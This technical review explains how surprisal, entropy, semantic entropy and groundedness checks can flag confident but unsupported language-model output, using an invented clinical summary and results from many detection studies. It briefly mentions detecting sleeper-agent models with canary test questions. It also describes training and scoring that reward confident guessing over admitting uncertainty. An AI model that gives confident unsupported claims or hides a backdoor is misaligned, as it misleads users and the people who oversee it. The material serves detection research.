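# Surprise and groundedness signals as runtime warnings of confident but unsupported language model output

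## Confident output without support, and what a runtime canary does

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong or unsupported. Researchers usually call such output hallucination, though they disagree about what the word covers. The hardest kind for a reader to spot is confident but unanchored output, in which the model gives its own words a high probability although no document, training data or reasoning supports them.

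Two kinds of signal can warn of confident but unsupported output while the model is still writing. A surprise signal measures how improbable the model's words are according to the probabilities the model itself assigns. A groundedness signal measures how far those words depend on something that supports them, such as a patient record. Either can serve as a runtime canary, a check that takes little compute, runs during generation or just after it, and sends suspect passages to a slower and more careful check. No single established method goes by this name. The evidence comes from related research on hallucination detection, uncertainty estimation, monitoring text as it is generated, and the faithfulness of written reasoning.

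### What a next-token probability means

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. A neural network then condenses the context, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far, into one vector of a few thousand numbers. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the inner product of the two gives that token a raw score, its logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

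$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The network outputs this whole distribution. Choosing a token from it is a separate step, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Chat systems usually draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, often after removing the least likely candidates. The system then adds the token to the context and repeats the computation.

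Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example. After "The Bank of Canada is expected to", a model might put 0.6 on "raise", 0.3 on "cut" and 0.1 on "hold". The 0.6 estimates how often text like this continues with "raise", not the odds of a rate rise. High probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to the token that came next in a large body of text, and no term in that objective measures whether the text is true.

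Even a well calibrated model's token probabilities don't measure whether its statements are true. Calibration here means that, for example, tokens given a probability of 0.6 come next 60% of the time. Later training on human preferences tends to make the problem worse, because it concentrates probability on favoured responses without a matching gain in accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that plausible errors persist because training and most benchmark scoring reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

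A model treats a document in the prompt as more context and computes probabilities the same way it would without one. A sentence can therefore be probable because the document supports it or because similar sentences are common in documents of that type, and the probability alone does not distinguish these cases.

### Three anchors and their errors

The following example is an invented one. A clinic's record reads: "Mr Lee, 71. Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 3 March." A model summarises it in four sentences:

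1. "The patient has atrial fibrillation."
2. "He takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily."
3. "He has no known drug allergies."
4. "Anticoagulation began in early spring."

Sentence 2 repeats the record. Sentence 4 follows from it, because apixaban is an anticoagulant and 3 March is early spring in the northern hemisphere. Sentences 1 and 3 are unsupported. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is a common reason to prescribe apixaban, but doctors also prescribe it for clots in the legs and lungs, and the record doesn't include a reason. The record also has no entry for allergies. "No known drug allergies" is a stock phrase in clinical notes, but a missing entry doesn't show that the patient has no known allergies.

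A statement's anchor is what the statement should rest on. For a summary, the anchor is the source text that the user supplied, and a statement the source doesn't support is an error. An unsupported statement can still be true. Mr Lee may well have atrial fibrillation, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) noted that output which a source neither supports nor contradicts is not always wrong. For summarisation, however, *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats any content without grounding in the input as an error. A true statement can also contradict its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001, so a model that answers 1998 is correct but contradicts the context.

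A model that follows a bad source can be confidently wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared three models' answers without context, with correct context and with misleading context. Misleading context turned some previously correct answers into errors, while the models' uncertainty stayed low. A groundedness signal that checks answers against the source would not flag those errors.

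When the user supplies no document, the model's output has to be supported by what it learned in training, and an unsupported claim is a false recollection. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes the unique collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The paper does not count an outdated answer as hallucination if it agrees with the training data, as when a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. False recollections are harder to check than unsupported summaries because the relevant evidence could be anywhere in the training data. Some are probably unavoidable. Aboulalaâ cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text.

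The 2022 survey uses "extrinsic" hallucination to mean output that cannot be verified from the source, while *HalluLens* uses it to mean output inconsistent with the training data. Stating whether output is being compared with the source or the training data avoids confusing the two.

The remaining anchor is the model's own preceding reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the error here is that those steps did not produce the answer. Pesaranghader and Li describe a related but different failure, in which a model correctly rejects a mortgage application but its reasoning cites an income-to-loan ratio above 0.7 where the guideline sets the threshold at 0.6. They recommend RACE, a method that scores reasoning and answer together, to flag right answers with wrong reasons. However, mistaken reasoning is still faithful if the model really relied on the wrong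 threshold, and flawless reasoning may have played no part in the answer. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what caused the answer.

### Surprise set against groundedness

Surprise and groundedness can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Nobody has run a model on Mr Lee's record, so the table shows where we expect its sentences to fall, based on how common each phrasing is in clinical writing.

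| | The source supports it | The source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low surprise** | Sentence 2: sound, and no alarm | Sentences 1 and 3: the target, and a surprise alarm misses it |
| **High surprise** | Sentence 4: sound, but a surprise alarm goes off | "The capital of France is Zurich": a surprise alarm catches it |

The Zurich sentence comes from *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which describes a monitor whose risk score jumps near the wrong city. An uncertainty signal is well suited to catching this kind of error because the model should assign the wrong city a low probability.

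Sentence 4 shows the opposite problem. The record supports it, but few summaries would word the fact that way, and unusual wording raises a surprise score as readily as invention does. A model can also be highly uncertain when the context states the answer. In an example from *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025), the context says that Normandy had long been exporting "fighting horsemen", but when asked about Norman exports, the model was uncertain whether the answer was armor, horses or knights.

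Sentences 1 and 3 are the reason to measure groundedness. Both are what a reader of clinical notes would expect, so the model can write them with little surprise. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) finds that hallucination and uncertainty generally rise together, except that errors stemming from wrong stored knowledge usually come with low uncertainty. Alansari and Luqman (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, their survey of detection methods. A surprise alarm with a threshold low enough to catch sentence 3 would also go off on a great deal of sound text. A groundedness signal has a better chance of catching it, for example by comparing the sentence's probability with and without the record.

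*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) has the closest published scheme. It sorts wrong answers by how certain the model is and by whether the right answer is stored in the model's parameters, which the paper tests by asking the model directly. It calls a confident error "certainty misalignment" if the right answer is stored, while a confident error without that knowledge is an uninformed guess. Stored knowledge is different from groundedness, because a model may have the uses of apixaban stored in its parameters and still have no basis for saying why Mr Lee takes it.

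Much of the research on hallucination detection does not isolate confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major venues from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods, the detectors flagged answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe" more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well overall by catching answers that were already hedged. Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if its wording contains no hedge, but such an answer may still contain improbable tokens.

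### What the canary does, and other uses of the word

A canary's alarm signals that a passage needs checking, without establishing that it is unsupported. In the clinical example, the alarm might send sentence 3 to a nurse or to a second model that compares it with the record. Because this more demanding check runs only on flagged passages, the canary can be crude, provided it flags the right ones.

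Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024), in *HalluCana*, use "canary" in nearly this sense. Before a response begins, a small classifier reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the response will be factual. If the prediction is bad enough, the system declines to answer. As the model writes, the system monitors the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. When entropy crosses a threshold, the system takes the three most likely next tokens, continues each for up to eight tokens, and uses a classifier to evaluate the results. On biographies of people, this improved the paper's index of generation quality by up to 2.5 times, with less than a sixth of the compute.

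The entropy trigger limits how often the check runs during writing, but it misses false words that the model writes with near certainty, because their entropy never crosses the threshold. Only the prediction made before the response can catch those words. Li and colleagues note that entropy in long text can also be high merely because the model could turn to any of several topics next. They use entropy to decide where to check and rely on the classifier for the judgement.

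Elsewhere in the field, "canary" can also mean a test question with a known answer. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses a pool of ten, such as "What is 2+2?", adds two to each prompt and compares the replies with earlier safe ones. *PRISM* (2026) does not use the word, but it describes a system that repeats its full test suite every day to catch changes in a deployed chatbot's behaviour. Such tests can reveal that a system has changed, but a clinician cannot use them to check whether today's summary of Mr Lee's record is sound.

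A canary string, by contrast, is a unique sequence of characters that dataset builders plant in their files so that they can later test whether a model trained on those files (*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). *BetterBench* (2024) recommends one for every public benchmark. Software engineers call the release of a new version in stages a canary deployment.

### Judging a score

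The usual summary of how well a score separates bad cases from good ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a surprise score ranks the summary's sentences in the order 4, 1, 3, 2, from highest to lowest. Two unsupported and two supported sentences make four pairs. Sentences 1 and 3 both rank above sentence 2 and below sentence 4, so two of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5. A groundedness score that ranked both unsupported sentences above both supported ones would have an AUROC of 1.

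An alarm needs a threshold, and AUROC does not supply one. If the threshold is high enough that only sentence 4 triggers the surprise alarm, the result is one false alarm and two missed cases. Lowering it enough to catch sentences 1 and 3 still leaves the false alarm on sentence 4, so the false-alarm rate is one in two sound sentences. Published results often give precision and recall instead. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* reports a token-level precision of 71.8% and a recall of 68.4% for wrong names and places. This means about 28% of the tokens it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about 32% of the tokens it should have flagged.

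AUROC over finished responses also doesn't measure how early a failure is detected. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a rule based only on the response-length cap reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on the Apertus model's failures but gave early warning of none of them.

### Three levels of access

The signals a monitor can compute depend on how much of the model its operator can see. Li and colleagues distinguish black-box methods, which use only the text, from grey-box methods, which use the output probabilities, and white-box methods, which use the internal activations.

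A monitor that sees only the model's text can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, which requires extra generations. It can also compare the text with an outside body of documents. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, do this with United States federal regulations. They measure whether the step from one sentence to the next resembles steps in the regulations, and sort the results into grounded, ungrounded and unsure. The average deviation rose modestly, from 1.23 for supported answers to 1.58 for contradicted ones.

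Surprise can be calculated directly from a model's output probabilities, without generating more text. Anyone who runs a model with public weights has the full distribution at every step, but many commercial interfaces do not return it. Pesaranghader and Li describe two workarounds: sampling repeatedly to estimate the distribution, or scoring the finished text with a different, open model. The second takes less computation, but it measures the other model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the text.

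Internal activations are the numbers a network computes before the logits. The probabilities and the text both derive from these activations, which can hold information that neither reveals. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, may be able to detect that information. Kim and colleagues found such latent signals more informative than output-level ones for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. But only someone who runs the model or has its developer's cooperation can access the activations. A hospital that buys summaries through an interface returning plain text can't read the activations or the surprise of "no known drug allergies", but it can still compare the sentence with the record.

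## Measuring surprise while the model writes

Surprise signals differ in which part of the model's probability distribution they use and in how they combine the values for many tokens into one score.

### Readings at a single token

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the prompt. Surprisal is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and one with a probability of 0.05 has 3.0 nats. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

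Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln P(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model's next-token distribution. In the Bank of Canada example, where the probabilities are 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy is 0.90 nats whichever word comes next. The surprisal is 0.51 nats if the word is "raise" and 2.30 nats if it is "hold". A monitor can compute the entropy before the system picks a token, but can compute the surprisal only afterward.

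The margin is the gap between the two most probable tokens:

$$m_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$$

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which is 0.3 in the example. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) averages it over all the tokens in an output. Because the margin depends only on the top two probabilities, it is zero both when two tokens have probability 0.5 each and when ten have 0.1 each, even though the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 2.30 nats in the second.

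Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 6 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among six equally likely tokens. The reciprocal of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) lists as a standard confidence score for a whole sequence.

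Most commercial interfaces that return probabilities return them only for the most likely tokens, often up to 20. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) measured 12 models and found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability, while the top token alone held 57% to 65%. Entropy computed from the top 20 is therefore close to the entropy over all tokens.

### From tokens to a sentence score

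The simplest way to score a sentence is to add up the surprisals of its tokens, but longer sentences get higher totals. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this makes the sums not comparable across inputs. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this because it has worked in practice, but note that it has little theoretical justification.

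A sentence's mean surprisal can hide an improbable token. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.05. The surprisals add up to 3.94 nats, so the mean is 0.39. A sentence whose ten tokens each have a probability of about 0.67 has the same mean but no improbable token. Averaging the probabilities instead hides the improbable token even more, since the first sentence has an arithmetic mean of 0.82 and a geometric mean of 0.67. *Probability is Not Enough* cites evidence that the arithmetic mean can be overconfident.

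The signal of an unsupported phrase is often concentrated in its first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses from four open models in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the unsupported words in answers and summaries written from a source. They compared unsupported tokens with sound ones, position by position. For the first token of an unsupported phrase, entropy reached an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, every signal they tried was only slightly better than chance, because once a wrong name or figure has begun, the rest is easy to predict. The typical phrase was six to eight tokens long, so a mean over the phrase mixes one informative value with several uninformative ones. Even for the first token, AUROC varied widely from one response to the next.

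Taking the maximum instead keeps the spike, which is 3.0 nats in the ten-token sentence, but a maximum grows with length too. If 2% of the tokens in sound text exceeded the threshold, independently of one another, a sound ten-token sentence would set off the alarm 18% of the time and a sound fifty-token sentence 64%. The maximum also doesn't show why the token was improbable. *ARES* (2025), which uses entropy to steer the training of reasoning models, describes single-token fluctuations as often dominated by ambiguous wording or local randomness.

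A sliding window is a compromise. It averages over $w$ neighbouring tokens and moves along the text one token at a time:

$$\bar{s}_{t,w} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+w-1} s_\tau$$

The sentence's score is then the score of its highest-scoring window. In the ten-token sentence, a three-token window peaks at 1.07 nats and a four-token window at 0.83, so with a threshold of 1.0 only the three-token window raises an alarm. Published window sizes vary far more. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) tests sizes that include 8, 16 and 2,048 tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that the median unsupported phrase in RAGTruth is five tokens long. A window much longer than the phrase dilutes its score, just as averaging over all the tokens does.

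Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum. They collect token entropies from answers known to be sound and compute $\hat{F}_0(z)$, the share of those entropies that are no higher than $z$. A new answer with mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ gets the score

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

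Across eight question-answering datasets and ten models, this score beat the other methods that need only one generation and its output probabilities. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers. After Villani and colleagues subtracted the difference in mean entropy between hallucinated and sound answers, the shape of the entropy distribution still helped distinguish the two. Their error guarantees assume that the token entropies of a sound answer are independent, which they concede is not strictly true. Under that assumption, the maximum term also approaches 1 as answers get longer, even when they are sound, so the score for long answers depends mostly on the mean.

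Another option is to score each claim separately. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. A single score for the whole sentence is 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't help a reader decide what to check. Scoring by phrase gives 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901". Finding the phrases requires a probe that reads the model's activations, so this method needs more access to the model than a mean or a maximum does. The choice of unit matters more for longer text, since *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as generations grow.

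### Scoring the clinical summary

The surprisals below are invented to match the pattern expected in Mr Lee's summary. The alarm goes off when a sentence's mean surprisal exceeds 1.0 nat.

| Sentence | Does the record support it? | Mean surprisal (nats) | Perplexity | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The patient has atrial fibrillation." | No | 0.6 | 1.8 | No |
| 2. "He takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily." | Yes | 0.3 | 1.3 | No |
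| 3. "He has no known drug allergies." | No | 0.2 | 1.2 | No |
| 4. "Anticoagulation began in early spring." | Yes | 1.8 | 6.0 | Yes |

The detector raises only one alarm, and it is false. Alansari and Luqman warn that uncertainty-based detection is highly sensitive to the choice of threshold, but here no threshold gives a good result. The threshold must be below 0.2 to catch sentence 3, and at that level all four sentences trigger the alarm. In the ranking used earlier to explain AUROC, sentence 3 ranked above sentence 2. With these values it ranks below sentence 2, which lowers the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.25, worse than chance.

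Scoring the summary as a whole doesn't help either. *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (2025) gives formulas for text split into claims, including the average and the highest of the claims' means. For Mr Lee's summary, the average is 0.73, which raises no alarm, and the highest is 1.8, which raises one because of the sentence that was merely worded oddly.

### What else raises surprise

Sentence 4 scores high because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. The model could have written that Mr Lee started a blood thinner in March, or that apixaban treatment dates from 3 March. If ten openings are equally likely, each has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, even if all ten lead to a correct sentence. Farquhar and colleagues point out that entropy in general has this problem, because token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to state with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues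 show the correct word "physicist" in the Marie Curie sentence with a moderate token score, because other words could easily have come there.

Rare names can also cause a spike in surprisal, even when they are correct. The vocabulary seldom has a token for an unusual surname, so the model writes it in pieces, and the first piece competes with those of many common names. The spike should be smaller if the name appears in the source, because the model can copy it. When the model relies on training instead, high surprisal could mean either that it invented the name or that the name is correct but obscure.

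Temperature is a setting of the system that has nothing to do with the facts. It divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and one above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. In the Bank of Canada example, the system draws "hold" about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 10% at 1, and 19% at 2. If the monitor calculates surprisal from the original probabilities, the average for the word drawn rises from 0.69 to 0.90 to 1.09 nats, although the network's output has not changed. If it uses the rescaled probabilities, the surprisal of "hold" falls from 3.83 nats at 0.5 to 1.65 at 2. A threshold chosen at one temperature, or for one kind of probability, doesn't carry over to another. The entropy of the original distribution at a given step does not depend on the token drawn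 at that step, but an unlikely draw becomes part of the context and affects every later step.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by measuring surprise over meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and the best-known version is that of Farquhar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, drawn at a temperature of 1.
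2. Group answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times why Mr Lee takes apixaban. Seven answers give atrial fibrillation as the reason and three give a blood clot, all in different words. The entropy is 2.30 nats if each wording counts as a separate outcome, but only 0.61 if answers with the same meaning are grouped together, which is called semantic entropy. If all ten answers gave atrial fibrillation, the semantic entropy would be zero, even though Mr Lee's record gives no reason for the prescription.

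This example uses counts in place of probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version, and it performs about as well as the original without access to the model's probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. The method is not intended for errors that a model repeats consistently. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers and 0.698 for asking the model how likely its answer was to be true. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages from all of these tasks, because with the passages the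 models made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore concern recall from training and give little evidence about summaries of a record.

The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave the exact date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in separate groups and classified a correct answer as a confabulation. Long texts are harder because a resampled sentence may be about something else. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

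The main drawback of semantic entropy as a runtime warning is the computation needed to generate extra answers and compare them. Later work has tried to reduce this. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes on the model's activations to predict semantic entropy without repeated samples, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that takes less computation. Current papers mostly use semantic entropy as the benchmark that less computationally demanding signals have to match.

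### Confidence at the first token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, ask whether sampling is needed at all. For short factual questions, they argue, the first word of the answer often settles which person or place the model will name, and the uncertainty should already be visible there. The model answers once, always taking the most likely token. The method skips spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most likely tokens at the first position with real content, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. First-token confidence is then

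$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities and $K$ is 100.

With four candidates, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.168 nats. Dividing by $\ln 4$ (1.386) gives 0.12, so the confidence is about 0.88. Four equal probabilities give a confidence of 0. If $K$ were 100, four equally likely candidates would give a confidence of 0.70 when the other 96 had zero probability. Because the confidence depends on $K$, a threshold is only meaningful for a fixed $K$.

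Gabriel and Wang tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, using versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven to eight billion parameters. The models had no documents to consult. They mainly compared it with a form of self-consistency, which treats disagreement among sampled answers as uncertainty. This version sampled ten extra answers, grouped them by meaning, and measured the share that agreed with the original.

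| Signal | Answers generated | PopQA AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

Gabriel and Wang's signal outperformed agreement in meaning across ten samples by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset, so they claim only that it matches the sampling method. Combining the two raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average, which suggests that the ten samples mostly recover information already present at the first token.

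The result covers a narrow task. Gabriel and Wang say they did not test long-form text, answers based on retrieved documents, other languages or larger models, and they don't expect the signal to catch false answers given with high confidence. They did not compare it with the probability of the whole answer, which also takes a single generation. An automatic judge from the Qwen family marked the answers, including those of the Qwen model. In Mr Lee's summary, it isn't clear which token to read, because the two unsupported sentences open with "The" and "He" and the disputed content comes later.

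### HALT and the shape of the signal

Shapiro and colleagues' method, HALT, keeps the whole sequence of values and trains a small network to learn which patterns matter. For each token, HALT takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, and adds five computed features, including the rank of the chosen token, the entropy among the alternatives alone, and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A recurrent network with five million parameters processes this sequence forwards and backwards, selects the 15% of positions where its own output is strongest, and gives one verdict for the whole response.

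The training set contained about 60,000 labelled responses. The tests covered ten groups of tasks, from chat and summarisation to arithmetic and coding, and counted reasoning errors as hallucinations along with false or unsupported statements. HALT scored 67.0 on macro-F1, which balances precision and recall and gives hallucinated and sound responses equal weight. Perplexity scored 34.0 and mean entropy 32.9, barely above the 32.7 that a detector would score by labelling every response the same way. Some of the gap between HALT and these two measures probably comes from using one threshold for all ten groups, since typical perplexity differs between code and conversation.

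A comparison of designs shows how much the sequence helps beyond training alone. Trained models that were given only summary statistics scored at most 43.0, while a network that read the sequence forwards scored 60.0 and one that read it in both directions scored 67.0. The forward score is more relevant to a runtime warning, because reading backwards requires the complete response. Shapiro and colleagues leave detection during generation to future work.

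On RAGTruth, HALT reached an AUROC of 0.71, perplexity 0.63 and mean entropy 0.37, a comparison that requires no common threshold. Mean entropy's score below 0.5 means that hallucinated responses tended to have lower average entropy than sound ones. Snel and Oh found an AUROC near 0.8 for entropy at the first unsupported token in the same dataset. The two results are not directly comparable, since one is for classifying responses and the other for classifying tokens, but together they show how much information can be lost by averaging over a whole response.

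Most of the test responses came from models other than Llama 3.1 8B. Shapiro and colleagues ran these responses through Llama and recorded the probability it gave to each word, so the surprise scores measure how unlikely the text was under Llama, not under the model that wrote it. In a smaller test, Llama wrote its own answers. This table's figures for rival methods come from another paper's experiments.

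| AUROC | CoQA (conversational questions) | SQuAD (questions on a passage) | XSum (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

SelfCheckGPT samples 20 more responses and checks each sentence of the original for contradictions with them. It did better than HALT on summaries and conversational questions, but much worse on SQuAD. HALT has to be trained separately for each model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector trained on Llama to probabilities from Qwen, its macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0, not far above the 50.7 of random guessing.

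### When someone swaps the model's words

Models could in principle report problems in their own text, making it unnecessary to read the probabilities. Cetoli (2026) tested this in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* by altering answers as models wrote them. Each time a model produced "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli ran 19 open models on 100 simple factual questions, pairing each question with 100 replacement words and the phrase "Mandela effect", the name for a shared false memory.

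In all 19 models, surprisal was higher over the eight tokens after a swapped word than in an untouched answer to the same question, by an average of 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.92 nats. Cetoli excluded the swapped word itself from the calculation because the model had not chosen it.

A jury of three language models judged that between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on an odd word, depending on the model that wrote them. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that did comment usually gave a false explanation, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Most often, in 62% to 97% of cases, the reply became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The size of the rise in surprisal did not predict whether a model would comment. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B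 remarked on it in 46% with a rise of only 0.18 nats.

This agrees with Gabriel and Wang's finding that a model's stated confidence is a weaker guide than its token probabilities. Cetoli's comparison is rough, however, because it compares the tokens after a swap with the average of a clean answer rather than with the same position in that answer. Some of the rise may also come from the incoherence that follows the swap. The figures are averages over thousands of trials, so they don't show how likely a single swap is to trigger an alarm. The replacement words were also nonsense in context, unlike "no known drug allergies", and Cetoli's results don't suggest that the words after such a stock phrase would become harder to predict.

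## Errors the model makes without surprise

A surprise signal works only if the model assigns wrong statements a lower probability than right ones. It often does, but several features of the training text and the training process can make a wrong statement the most probable one.

### How a false statement becomes probable

Some falsehoods are common in the training text. If a misconception appears there more often than its correction, a model that has learned the text well will give the misconception a higher probability. More training on the same kind of text would lower the misconception's surprisal further.

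Stock phrases such as "He has no known drug allergies" are likely whatever the facts of the case. If nine in ten clinical notes contain that phrase, a calibrated model will produce it about nine times in ten, including for patients nobody has asked about allergies.

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring also encourages errors. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If the benchmark deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%. Training a model to score well under the first rule moves probability from "I don't know" to specific answers. That alone doesn't make a guess confident, because the probability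 could still be spread over many answers.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training seems to cause much of this concentration of probability. In post-training, developers train a base model, which has learned only to continue text, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI reported a loss of calibration from this training in 2023, and *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines that loss at a single token.

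Yeom and colleagues gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of a series of Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could have begun a correct one. In one case, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral, and the tokens that could have begun it had a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". The most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.312, which began a different answer. A system that always takes the most likely token would therefore answer wrongly, although the correct answer had more probability in total.

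A wrong answer counts as a commitment failure if the tokens that could begin the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. Such failures made up 16% of wrong answers from the smallest instruction-tuned Llama and 47% from the largest. The number of commitment failures also rose, from 401 to 780, although total wrong answers fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

These figures probably overstate how often the model had the right answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched a correct answer and the model went wrong later, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" for Adam Smith. The measure counts the probability of "Adam" toward the correct answer, even though both names begin with "Adam". Cases where the first token ruled out the correct answer made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

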